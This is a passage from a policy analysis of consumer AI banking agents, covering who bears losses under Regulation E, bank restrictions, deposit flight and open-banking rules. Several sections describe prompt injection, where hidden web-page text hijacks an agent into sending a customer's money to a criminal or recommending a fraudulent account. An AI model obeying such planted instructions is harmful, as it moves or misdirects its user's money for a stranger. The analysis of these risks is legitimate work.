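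A read-only agent can also give bad advice. Suppose planted text persuades it to recommend a fraudulent savings account to the customer with $15,000, who then logs in and sends $9,000. The agent did not move the money, and the bank received a genuine instruction from its customer. Chen and colleagues found that attacks on an agent's answers succeeded more often than attacks meant to make it change something, so a criminal may find it easier to mislead the customer this way than to make an agent carry out an unauthorised transfer.

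The customer at least gets a chance to stop and check, and so does the bank, which might warn about a payment to a new account. An agent that only read bank data and couldn't browse the web or send messages while doing so would be even safer, but much less useful, since it couldn't look up the savings rates the customer had asked about.

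## Who pays when an agent sends money wrongly?

In the United States, the customer probably pays if their agent makes a mistake, and the bank usually pays if a thief uses the customer's stolen password. It is unclear who pays if a stranger hijacks the agent. The answers come mainly from Regulation E, the federal rule on who bears the loss from unauthorised electronic transfers out of consumer accounts. The rule implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, and neither mentions AI agents.

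### When is a transfer unauthorised?

A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it, under the Act's definition as quoted in National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act*. If an agent moves $4,000 into the customer's own savings account at another bank without asking, the customer still has the money, so the transfer probably isn't unauthorised.

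The definition has an exception that matters a great deal for agents. A transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the "card, code, or other means of access" to the account, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

A password counts as a means of access. Under the official commentary, a customer who lets someone such as a family member or co-worker make some transfers is fully liable for any that go beyond that permission (an older version of the commentary appears in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*).

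If a transfer is unauthorised, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limits.

| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the password was lost or stolen | $50 |
| After that, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the transfer | $500 |
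| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for earlier transfers, and everything taken between the end of the 60 days and the report |

Even under the higher limits, a customer who reports late loses more than $50 only if money leaves the account after the deadline and the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the transfer. The bank can't charge the customer anything unless it gave them the required notices about liability beforehand.

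Carelessness does not raise the liability limits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the rule, said in its *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) that banks can't consider a customer's negligence when they decide who is liable. A customer therefore keeps the protection after leaving a password on a note beside the computer, but may lose it after giving the password to a carefully chosen agent.

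Regulation E generally does not cover wire transfers, business accounts or payments for securities bought through a broker. A separate rule limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. At a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, panellists discussed how credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds to dispute an agent's purchase, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

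### Is an AI agent a person?

The exception applies to a person who received the means of access from the customer. According to the text published by Lexaris, the regulation counts both human beings and organisations, such as corporations, as persons. Muse is not a human being or an organisation, but Meta is a corporation.

A court could treat Muse as a tool, like a program that pays the same bill every month. The customer would then have made the transfer, so it would not be unauthorised. A court could instead decide that Meta made the transfer with a password the customer supplied, and the exception would apply. If the court found that Muse was acting for itself, no "person other than the consumer" would have made the transfer, so the definition would not cover the transfer.

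If the agent simply makes a mistake, the customer bears the loss under all three interpretations. Whether software can be a person matters much more when a criminal is also involved.

Commentators disagree about how settled the question of who pays is. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal alert, calls the dispute between customer and bank "largely settled" and concludes that customers who give their credentials to a human or an AI are responsible for the transfers that follow, unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank had breached its own security procedures. Backbase's *AI in banking* leaves open whether an AI agent counts as an authorised delegate in the way a person would. Backbase sells software for controlling what agents may do, so it has an interest in presenting the law as uncertain. The legal alert is more convincing about ordinary mistakes, because the commentary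 already covers a human helper who exceeds their authority. Neither view settles who pays when an outsider takes over the agent.

### A thief steals the password

Suppose the customer with $15,000 in checking types their bank password into a fake login page, and a thief uses it to transfer $4,000 out of the account. The CFPB's position is that a customer tricked into revealing a password has not "furnished" it to the thief, so the transfer is unauthorised. If the customer reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, they lose at most $50 and the bank bears at least $3,950.

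Waiting to report a stolen password could cost the customer more. If they learn of the theft on Monday but don't tell the bank, and the thief sends the $4,000 on Friday, they could lose $500. The bank would bear the other $3,500.

The result should be the same if the thief stole the password from the company that runs the customer's agent, because the customer gave the password to that company and not to the thief. A bank might argue that sharing the password made the theft possible, but that is close to arguing that the customer was negligent, which the CFPB does not allow.

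### The agent misreads a request

Suppose the customer has given Muse the password and asks it to pay a roofer $4,000. The customer's payee list includes two contractors with similar names, and Muse pays the wrong one.

The bank probably owes the customer nothing. The customer gave Muse the means of access and permission to make a payment, and Muse misused both, much like the co-worker in the commentary. The transfer therefore doesn't count as unauthorised and the $50 limit doesn't apply, so the customer loses the whole $4,000 unless someone else repays it.

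The wrong contractor generally has no right to keep money sent by mistake, and the bank may help by asking for it back. But the customer still has to pay the roofer, and may have to sue if the contractor refuses to return the money or has spent it.

The exception covers transfers by someone who received the password from the customer, whether or not that person had authority for the particular payment. That is a difficulty for a customer who argues that Muse had no actual authority to pay anyone but the right roofer, even though this is true in ordinary language.

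### Planted text hijacks the agent

In the third version, Muse is comparing savings rates when it reads a page with hidden instructions to send $4,000 to a criminal's account. Muse sends the money, using the password the customer gave it. The customer notices that evening and calls the bank.

The customer loses at most $50 if the transfer is unauthorised, but $4,000 if the exception applies. The result depends largely on whether Muse or the criminal made the transfer.

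The customer can argue that the criminal made the transfer, since the criminal chose the amount and the recipient and Muse only carried out the order. The customer never gave the criminal any access. The official commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised when someone gets the means of access from the customer through fraud.

The bank can reply that the criminal never had the password, and that Muse, which did, filled in and submitted the form. On this view, the hijacking is another case of a helper exceeding its authority.

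Two more familiar cases lead to opposite results. If the customer had given the password to a sister, and a con artist persuaded her to send $4,000, the sister would have made the transfer herself, so the customer would probably bear the loss. But if a criminal took remote control of the customer's laptop and sent the money, the transfer would be unauthorised.

Prompt injection resembles both cases. Muse looks like the deceived sister because the attacker only supplies text and never controls the machine. But Muse also follows the attacker's instructions instead of the customer's, which makes it look more like the laptop.

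Although the wording of the exception slightly favours the bank, the customer has the better argument about its purpose. A customer who shares a password can choose a trustworthy helper and supervise them, but can do little about a stranger who hides instructions in a web page. Banks will probably refuse such claims at first, but a court could well side with the customer.

The result could depend on what the customer approved. If the request from Muse's Sentinel accurately showed the amount and recipient, and the customer approved it without reading it, the bank could say the customer had authorised that exact transfer. The customer's claim would be stronger if they had approved something different or received no request at all.

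### Does using an agent transfer the liability?

On the 13 October earnings call, Dimon warned that customers who authorise an outside agent to enter their account must take responsibility for that decision, 凤凰网 reported. Beliūnas argued that sharing a password is a "liability transfer" under Regulation E.

When agents make ordinary mistakes, the loss doesn't move from the bank to the customer, because the bank was never liable for them. Regulation E would not have helped a customer who picked the wrong roofer by hand, since it protects customers only from transfers that other people make. An agent might make these mistakes more or less often than its user.

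If a thief logs in with a stolen password and takes $4,000, the bank bears at least $3,950 of the loss, provided the customer reports it promptly. If the thief instead gets the customer's own agent to send the money, the customer may bear all of it. Sharing a password with an agent can therefore remove protection the customer used to have. However, if a thief steals the password from the agent's maker, the bank should still bear most of the loss.

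Dimon's warning also depends on the bank being able to prove what happened. The Act puts the burden on the bank to show that a transfer was authorised. A correct password is useful evidence but doesn't settle the question, because thieves also use correct passwords. The bank would need to show that an agent made the transfer and that the customer had given the agent access, but banks often can't recognise agents.

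The best evidence may be Muse's record of its actions, which the customer can see but the bank can't. Customers would have a reason to produce the record if a thief stole the money while the agent was working properly, and a reason not to mention the agent if it had made a mistake. PYMNTS described a similar problem with shopping, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

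### What is Bank of America still working out?

In October, Moynihan said Bank of America had not yet established who was ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. By late November, the bank had told customers they were responsible for what agents do with their logins, according to industry coverage relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*.

These statements may concern different kinds of access, which would explain why they appear to conflict. If customers hand over a password against the bank's wishes, existing law gives the bank a fairly strong position when the agent makes a mistake. If the bank deliberately lets an agent in, it has to decide what counts as the customer's approval and whether the agent's maker should repay the bank when something goes wrong. Regulation E doesn't settle how a bank and a technology company should divide a loss, but they can settle that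 by contract.

Albu reported that officials also believed the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise autonomous systems to make transactions and who is liable when something goes wrong. Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in people using agents for financial transactions. Bank of America's uncertainty is therefore reasonable, but it is a weaker reason to block an agent that only reads balances, since that agent can't make payments.

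### Can a bank's terms move the loss to the customer?

Several banks, including Wells Fargo, rewrote their terms in the autumn. Wells Fargo's summary of the changes, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says only that the bank "may" treat an outside AI tool's requests as the customer's own. The bank also reserved the right to block certain tools, but this does not mean it has blocked any.

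Faisal quoted a rule in Wells Fargo's agreement that an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not monitor or review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated them through prompt injection, and it makes customers solely responsible for keeping agents within their authority. The agreement's definition of an agent also includes software that takes non-autonomous action, so it could cover an ordinary bookkeeping script.

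These terms extend an older rule about people. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) in force from May already made customers responsible, unless the law prohibited it, for transactions by anyone they had authorised, including ones they "did not want or intend".

Citi went further in one respect. In the week before 21 November, it changed its online terms to treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to the Korean report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). PNC and Citizens, two large regional banks, had also changed their terms.

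A bank's terms cannot override Regulation E. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive customers' rights under it, and the official commentary rules out terms that raise a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers above the regulation's limits. The CFPB has said of a very similar situation that a bank cannot rely on a term that removes these protections because the customer shared account information with a third party, although the customer may in fact have given that third party authority.

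The new terms therefore mostly restate existing law when the agent sends the $4,000 to the wrong roofer. When a thief uses a stolen password, the terms can't make the customer pay more than the legal limit. Citi's term on hacking looks particularly doubtful when a hacker takes the login from the agent's maker and uses it directly.

The terms matter most when planted text hijacks an agent. It is an open question whether the resulting transfer is authorised. Wells Fargo and Citi treat it as authorised in their terms, but a court would not have to agree. If the law treats the transfer as unauthorised, those terms would take away a right that the Act protects. Faisal noted that Wells Fargo's liability provisions apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", which leaves room for this argument.

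Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, wrote that the banks were in effect telling customers they're on their own if an agent is hacked or makes a mistake. This fairly describes the banks' message but not the law. Some customers may believe the message and never claim money their bank owes them.

Businesses have much less protection. Wells Fargo's section on agents also covers business banking, but Regulation E does not. Under the state laws that usually govern a business's electronic payments, the business could bear the loss even from a payment made with a stolen password, if the bank had followed a reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. A sole trader who lets an agent pay invoices from a business account therefore takes a larger risk than someone who uses an agent for household bills.

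### Telling the bank to stop

If a customer tells the bank that an agent no longer has permission, any later transfer by the agent would be unauthorised, and the ordinary limits on the customer's liability would apply.

Disconnecting the bank inside Muse may not end the customer's responsibility, because it notifies Meta but not the bank. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the customer stays responsible until the bank learns of the change. The terms also require the customer to keep evidence of having withdrawn the agent's access and to produce it on request.

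The evidence requirement may be hard to enforce against consumers. According to the text published by GovInfo, a customer reporting an unauthorised transfer satisfies the Act by taking reasonable steps to give the bank the relevant information, even if no particular employee receives it. A court might well apply the same test to a customer who withdraws an agent's permission. Still, a dated message to the bank would be much easier to prove than a phone call.

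### What does the agent's maker owe?

A customer who can't recover the $4,000 from the bank may try to recover it from the company that made the agent. The legal alert on agentic payments calls this the greater risk, because the law on such claims is less settled. The customer might claim that the company broke its contract, was negligent or sold a defective product. For each claim, the customer would have to show more than that the agent got something wrong, and the company could point to its warnings that agents make mistakes.

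Technology companies usually limit what they owe. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under a similar cap, someone who had paid Meta $20 a month for Muse for a year could recover at most $240 of a $4,000 loss, and a user of the free version at most $100. Some states restrict such caps, so courts might not always enforce them.

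Muse's purchase protections don't cover bank transfers either, so the bank and the agent's maker could both disclaim responsibility for a customer's loss.

Meta might itself have duties under Regulation E. The CFPB explains that the rule treats a company as a financial institution if it issues a means of access to an account and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it holds no deposits. Some bill-payment and person-to-person payment services qualify. A customer could argue that Muse's login has become a means of access to their bank account. Meta could reply that it supplies a general assistant and has never agreed to provide transfers. If the customer won, Meta would have to investigate errors and limit the customer's losses much as a bank does. But these duties would help mainly with unauthorised transfers, and the payment to the wrong roofer might not count as one.

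Some officials support making AI companies pay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that AI labs should not receive immunity from liability, and that the best way to ensure safety was to hold developers responsible for their products, 凤凰网 reported. At The Clearing House's conference, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

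Bessent's testimony is less useful to customers than it may sound, because refusing AI companies immunity leaves existing law in place. Under that law, the customer still has to prove a claim and get past the company's terms. The New York attorney's proposal would help the customer whose agent paid the wrong roofer, and it would give the company that designs the agent a stronger reason to prevent mistakes. But someone would have to establish what the customer told the agent to do, and "pay the roofer" leaves a lot for the agent to interpret.

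### Regulators, Congress and the courts

According to 凤凰网, no federal law comprehensively divides responsibility among an AI system's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that federal banking agencies had excluded AI agents from their guidance during 2026. State attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction.

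PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* reported on 7 December 2026 that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to use their new terms to hold customers liable for what AI agents do. The examination is at an early stage, and regulators may decide that the terms are lawful. They could also object to how banks describe the terms to customers, even if the terms contain a phrase that preserves customers' legal rights.

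No court appears to have ruled on how Regulation E applies to a personal AI agent. Lawyers told Law360 (*AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*) that the use of agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. A ruling may take a while, partly because Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and waives class actions. A customer who lost $4,000 may not find a claim worth pursuing alone, and an arbitrator's decision would not bind other banks or customers.

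## Are the banks also protecting cheap deposits?

The banks are probably protecting cheap deposits, at least partly. Several have told regulators they worry that agents will drain deposits by moving idle cash to accounts that pay more, according to 财联社's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), a Chinese report. But banks also have genuine security and liability reasons to keep agents out, and they don't seem to have disclosed how much each reason mattered.

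### How banks profit from idle cash

A bank pays little or no interest on most checking accounts, and lends or invests the money at a much higher rate. The interest it earns minus the interest it pays is called net interest income. If a bank pays 0.1% on a $10,000 balance and earns 4% on it (an illustrative rate), it pays the customer $10 a year, earns $400 and keeps $390. The $390 isn't all profit, because some of it pays for branches, cash machines and apps that customers use without a separate fee.

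Banks can keep paying low rates because few customers move their money. According to *The end of inertia*, an article by the consultancy McKinsey, most people either don't notice what rate they get or lack the time to find a better one. In June 2025 US banks paid an average of 0.07% on interest-bearing checking accounts and 0.38% on savings accounts, while the best online savings accounts paid more than 4%.

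A customer would need to give an agent instructions only once. In McKinsey's example, a customer asks an agent to keep $1,000 in checking, move anything above that to a high-yield savings account, and top up checking if it falls below $500. The agent monitors the balance, compares rates at different banks and moves cash back in time for bills. Customers can already schedule a fixed monthly transfer, but an agent could also allow for an unusually large bill, or move the savings again when another bank raised its rate.

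### What is the money worth?

The most widely quoted warning came in late September 2026 from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*, Slok argued that Muse and similar agents could soon automatically move household cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, compared with the national checking average of 0.1%. 金融界 reported that SoFi, an online financial company Slok gave as an example, was paying 4.5%. On $10,000, a household would earn $10 a year before tax at 0.1%, $330 at 3.3% and $500 at 5%.

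| Interest rate | Interest in a year | Gain over the average checking account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 | – |
| 3.3% | $330 | $320 |
| 4.5% | $450 | $440 |
| 5% | $500 | $490 |

The customer with $15,000 in checking, who can spare $9,000 of it, would gain $288 to $441 a year by moving that money. That is a useful sum for a few minutes' work, but many people evidently don't claim it. In October 2025 Pradip Patiath, a senior partner at McKinsey, imagined an agent telling a customer that moving their money could save $2,000 a year. To gain that much from interest alone at the rates Slok quoted, the customer would need roughly $41,000 to $62,500 in an average checking account.

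Customers keep about $1.6 trillion at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo in accounts that pay no interest, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). 财联社 reported that these deposits equal 16% of the three banks' liabilities, and that paying depositors 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year.

The $47 billion is close to a worst case, because the banks would pay that much only if they had to pay 3% on every dollar. Much of the $1.6 trillion is probably money that businesses keep ready for wages and suppliers, or that households need for bills. If customers moved a tenth of it elsewhere and the banks replaced it with funding at 3%, that funding would cost them about $4.8 billion a year.

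But banks might not be able to pay higher rates only to customers who use agents. A bank that raises its advertised rate to keep those customers generally has to pay the new rate to everyone with that type of account. Paying just 1% on all $1.6 trillion would cost $16 billion, more than three times as much as losing a tenth of those deposits. Banks therefore have equally strong reasons to keep their rates unchanged while few customers leave and to worry about anything that makes leaving easy.

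### Forecasts and early results

Slok warned that if every household used an agent to get the best return on its cash, banks could lose much of the cheap money they lend out, and the whole financial system would have a problem. Not every household will do this soon. Slok's employer, Apollo, sells investments that compete with bank deposits, so it could benefit if savers became less loyal to their banks. Vigna (2026), in *Those sleepy deposits that are 90% of your customers are waking up*, judged that Slok might be premature, though not by much.

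McKinsey made a similar argument in October 2025, when it estimated that banks worldwide could lose up to $170 billion in profit if they did not adapt to customers using AI to manage their money, according to Bloomberg Law's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). A loss of that size would be about 13% of the global industry's 2025 net income of $1.3 trillion.

A more recent McKinsey estimate is lower. *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that $65 billion of net interest income on retail and commercial deposits is at risk in McKinsey's base case. The two estimates measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that McKinsey has become less worried. For the $47 billion figure to be right, three US banks would have to suffer almost three quarters of the deposit loss in McKinsey's base case.

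Abbott, in *The AI prompt that could wipe out banks' net interest income*, cited an estimate from Accenture, another consultancy, that a 15% fall in the margin on deposits and a 5% fall in the margin on loans would put about 22% of US banks' pretax income at risk. Both consultancies advise banks on responding to AI, and alarming forecasts help them win that work. Their figures are better evidence of what bank executives were hearing before October than of what will happen.

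Banks' results so far show no obvious damage. *Global Banking Annual Review 2026* (Dallerup, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) reports that US banks' net interest margin, which compares net interest income with the assets that produce it, rose by 0.09 percentage points in 2025. Wells Fargo's net interest income rose 5% to $12.52 billion in the third quarter of 2026. We can't learn much about Muse's effect from these figures, because Muse did not exist in 2025 and was available for only about three weeks of that quarter.

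Bank shares fell as Muse spread, but the timing alone is poor evidence that investors sold because of Muse. The KBW Bank Index, which tracks large US banks, peaked in August, before Muse launched on 8 September, and had fallen more than 12% by 13 October. Shetti (2026), in *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income*, attributed the fall to investors' fear that further interest rate rises by the Federal Reserve would slow the economy. Some investors may still have sold because of Muse, especially as customers gain more from having an agent move their cash when rates are higher.

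### Would customers actually move their money?

Wells Fargo chief executive Charles Scharf thinks the fear is greatly exaggerated. He said on the bank's 13 October earnings call that higher-rate accounts have existed for years and that savers can quickly open one online, 凤凰网 reported.

Scharf is right that agents don't give savers access to anything new. But if customers could always get 4% and stayed at 0.1%, the effort of looking and switching probably kept them there, and an agent would reduce that effort. Scharf also runs one of the three banks with $1.6 trillion at stake and was speaking to investors, so he had good reason to sound calm.

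Customers' past behavior gives some support to both sides. McKinsey found that US balances in accounts paying no interest grew 28% a year over five years, compared with 3% for accounts that pay interest. Those years probably included the pandemic, when many people built up cash, so inertia isn't the only explanation. Still, that growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers watch their rates closely.

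However, many savers moved their cash without an agent's help when rates rose sharply in 2022. Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund launched in 2013, had attracted $268 billion of idle cash by 2017. Raisin, a mainly European marketplace for savings accounts, has placed more than $80 billion at over 250 banks. So a large minority of savers can move within a few years if the gain is clear and switching is easy. None of these cases shows how many people would let software decide where to put their money.

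Surveys suggest that people are interested in using AI to manage their money. Abbott reported that 71% of customers told Accenture they would use an AI assistant to manage all their banking relationships, and 55% would trust a generative AI platform to provide it. PYMNTS found that 37% of AI "power users" already rely on AI as their main tool for managing money. But power users are an unusual group, and people who say in a survey that they would use an assistant may not trust one with their savings.

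There are also practical obstacles. McKinsey noted that rapid transfers between several accounts can look like money laundering and trigger a bank's alerts, and that many US banks still depend on slow payment systems. Because of those slow systems, an agent that moved money out of an account might not get it back in time to pay a bill the next day.

### Could fast withdrawals bring down a bank?

Banks also have a less self-interested reason to worry about deposits. They make long-term loans with money that customers can withdraw at any time. If too many customers leave at once, a bank has to borrow at short notice or sell its investments, possibly at a loss. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, who had phones and computers but no AI agents, withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

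Slok called the danger an "agentic bank run", but in an ordinary run people panic because they think their bank will fail. The savers Slok described are looking for a better rate, so they can leave gradually, and most of their money ends up at another bank. For this reason, Beliūnas (2026) argued in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money* that Muse threatens banks' profits long before it threatens their deposits. If $9,000 moves from JPMorgan to SoFi, JPMorgan loses cheap funding, but the money stays in the banking system.

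Agents could still make an ordinary run worse. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) described tools that would instantly move deposits according to criteria the customer set, including a bank's interest rate and apparent safety. It also warned that identity checks might not stop such tools from opening new accounts once a customer had uploaded the necessary documents. Many agents reading the same bad news about a bank could therefore withdraw money within minutes, while their owners slept.

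Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, similarly warned on 16 November that agents might move deposits faster than banks could respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr does not profit from cheap deposits, so the concern cannot be put down entirely to banks defending their margins.

It isn't clear that agents like Muse would all withdraw deposits at once. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin published by the European Central Bank, compared two kinds of AI in simulations. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to extreme behaviour resembling a bank run. Language models, which reason about the situation, were less prone to it, though their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. The result is mildly reassuring because Muse runs on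 a language model, but a simulation leaves out much of what happens in a real crisis.

Deposit insurance should also help. The US government normally insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so an agent managing $10,000 has little reason to move it out of a struggling bank. Large business balances are a greater danger because most of the money may be uninsured. Mukherjee expects companies to also let software choose where to keep their cash, through treasury platforms such as Kyriba or business software from SAP and Oracle. Blocking Muse from household accounts would do little to reduce the risk from these business balances.

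### Can the bans reveal the banks' motives?

A bank worried only about theft and a bank worried only about deposits would differ most clearly in their rules on transfers to a customer's own account at another bank. In such a transfer, the bank loses cheap funding, but the customer still has the money. A bank worried only about theft could allow these transfers once it had verified who owned the other account, while a bank protecting its deposits would want to stop them.

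No bank appears to have announced an exception for transfers to a customer's own account elsewhere. Citi rules out all transactions by outside agents on its platforms, and JPMorgan's ban on moving money seems just as broad. The banks could be protecting deposits, but they could also simply be cautious, since checking who owns an account elsewhere takes work and a fraudster can open one in the victim's name.

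Moving $10,000 from checking into an average savings account at the same bank would cost the bank only about $38 a year in interest, at the 0.38% rate that McKinsey reported. Citi's wording seems to forbid agents from making even these transfers, and protecting cheap deposits is a weak explanation for that part of the ban. More likely, Citi wants no outside agent using a customer's login, whatever the agent plans to do.

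Security also explains Bank of America's rule better than protecting cheap deposits does. Requiring customers to approve outgoing money would catch many of an agent's mistakes, but it would do little to keep deposits at the bank, because customers will often approve a transfer with one tap if they learn it will earn them an extra $400 a year.

The banks still allow read-only access, which is also some evidence that they aren't protecting cheap deposits. An agent that can see a balance can tell the customer how much interest they are missing and name a better account, and a bank determined to keep its customers ignorant would block that too. But the customer still has to open the account and transfer the money, and many people will put it off, so read-only access may cost banks much less than it seems to.

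JPMorgan itself plans to offer nearly the same service that McKinsey imagined an outside agent providing. In April, five months before Muse launched, Dimon said the bank intended to make it much easier for clients to move money automatically between checking and higher-yielding brokerage products (McDonald, 2026, *JPMorgan intends to make money movement easier in 2026*). A feature called Smart Cash would do this so that clients could "maximize yield while managing day-to-day cash flow" (quoted in Crane Data, 2026). Eventually, AI would help them predict their bills.

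Smart Cash shows that JPMorgan is willing to give up some cheap deposits, which a bank whose only aim was to keep idle cash at 0% would not do. But the bank has described moving the money only into brokerage products, presumably its own, so it could keep the client and earn fees on the investments. An outside agent might send the same cash to SoFi. The plan also seems to be part of JPMorgan's wealth management business, and it is unclear whether someone with only a checking account could use it.

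The security argument can also explain Smart Cash, because the bank would control the software and the destination, and the client would not have to share a password. JPMorgan could make its motives clearer in two ways. If it let approved outside agents make the same transfers between checking and brokerage accounts, that would suggest it mainly cared about where the money ended up. If it let Smart Cash send money to a client's savings account at another bank, that would suggest it mainly cared about who controlled the transfer.

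Consultants have openly advised banks on how to keep deposits. Abbott suggested that banks build tools in their own apps to find customers better rates before outside AI companies did. Mukherjee argued that banks offering their own agents to companies could keep both the relationship and the deposits. Christoph Stegmeier of the consultancy Simon-Kucher told 财联社's source that banks needed to make deposits "stickier", for example by giving loyal customers better loan terms. This advice shows that banks had a commercial motive and a plan available, but it doesn't show that they restricted agents for that reason.

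Schwab has a similar interest, although it is mainly a broker. Brokers earn money by keeping clients' uninvested cash in low-rate accounts, and AI tools that move the cash could reduce that income, according to Loesch (2026), in *Will AI Transform How Cash Sweeps are Managed?*. Yet Schwab lets some clients trade through AI models, which could in principle move idle cash into a better-paying fund. Like JPMorgan, it seems more willing to lose cheap cash when the client's money stays with the firm.

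If deposits were the main motive, banks with the most cheap deposits should be the strictest, and institutions that pay high rates should welcome agents that bring them new customers. That roughly fits the pattern so far, since the largest banks have restricted agents while Robinhood and some smaller banks have let them in. But smaller institutions may also accept more risk to grow, and the largest banks have more customers to protect and more to lose from a scandal. Better evidence would be a large bank with few cheap deposits that let agents move money, or a small bank that paid high rates but kept them out.

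## May a bank refuse an agent its customer has chosen?

In the United States, a bank can almost certainly stop a customer's agent from moving money, because no federal law gives outside companies a right to do that. It is less clear whether a bank may also refuse an agent that only reads the account. A CFPB rule largely answered that question, but a judge has barred the agency from enforcing the rule, and the agency is now rewriting it.

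### What the 2024 rule covered

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to the information a bank holds about their accounts. Congress left the details to the CFPB, which finished its rule in October 2024. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had until 1 April 2026 to open dedicated connections for outside developers, and many did so early because customers wanted them, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*.

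The rule covered consumer checking and savings accounts, credit cards and digital wallets. A bank had to share the balance, at least 24 months of transactions, upcoming bills and the account's terms, including its interest rate. The bank could not charge for this.

An outside company could request the data if it told the customer what it wanted and why, got their signed consent and promised to take only what the service reasonably needed. Consent lasted a year at most. The company couldn't use the data for targeted advertising, which would matter more to Meta than to most makers of agents.

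The rule gave no right to move money because Section 1033 grants a right to information. The rule did cover the account and routing numbers that a payment company needs to collect money by direct debit, so an agent working with such a company might have arranged a payment that way. But a bank did not have to let the agent make a transfer from inside the account. The rule would have allowed the October bans on transfers even if it had been in full effect.

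### Is the rule still in force?

The CFPB tried to get rid of the rule but never formally withdrew it, though reports have described it as withdrawn, suspended or under revision. Banking groups, including the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, sued as soon as the rule came out. In May 2025 the CFPB, by then under leadership chosen by President Trump, told the court it considered the rule unlawful. The Financial Technology Association, a trade group, stepped in to defend it. That July the CFPB changed course and said it would write a new version, and in October the judge barred it from enforcing the old one in the meantime.

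The April 2026 deadline therefore passed without effect. According to *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (Berry, 2026), the Trump administration was reviewing a draft of the new proposal on 5 August. It is unclear whether the CFPB published the proposal in the autumn. Even if it did, the agency would still have to take comments and issue a final version before replacing the 2024 rule. In early December the 2024 rule was therefore most likely still on the books, but the CFPB could not enforce it.

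A customer could argue that the right in the Dodd-Frank Act exists even without a working rule. Banks can answer that Congress made the right "subject to rules prescribed by the Bureau".

### Representative or unvetted third party?

The customer's best legal argument is that this part of the Dodd-Frank Act defines "consumer" to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Muse itself is probably none of these, since Congress was thinking of people and organisations, but Meta could be. On this reading, sharing data with Meta is like sending an accountant to collect bank statements, and the bank can't choose whom the customer sends.

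Many states already limit when a bank may refuse a human agent. In New York, for example, a bank that unreasonably refuses a valid power of attorney may have to pay damages. But the bank can inspect a signed power of attorney, which names a particular person, whereas it has nothing comparable to inspect when Muse enters a correct password.

The banking groups that sued the CFPB argued that "representative" means only someone with a duty to act in the customer's interest, such as a trustee, and not just any company that sells the customer a service. The CFPB asked the public about this question when it began its rewrite in August 2025. Meta could have trouble meeting the narrower reading, because it hopes to earn money from what people buy through Muse, while a trustee has to put the customer first.

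Banks also have a safety argument that doesn't depend on the definition. Their supervisors expect them to manage the risks that outside companies create, and a bank can't do that for a company it has never examined. The 2024 rule let a bank refuse access on security grounds if its reason related to a specific risk and it applied the same standard to everyone. A bank could have used this to turn away an agent whose maker stored data carelessly, but a ban on every outside agent would have been harder to justify because it treats Muse and a hobbyist's script alike.

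JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi and Schwab mostly avoid this difficulty by leaving read-only connections open. Their bans on agents using passwords are also consistent with the 2024 rule, which did not allow outside companies to use a customer's login on the new connections. The customer therefore has a strong argument for letting an agent read data through an aggregator, which these institutions have mostly conceded, but a weak one for letting it log in or make transfers.

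### How JPMorgan came to charge for data

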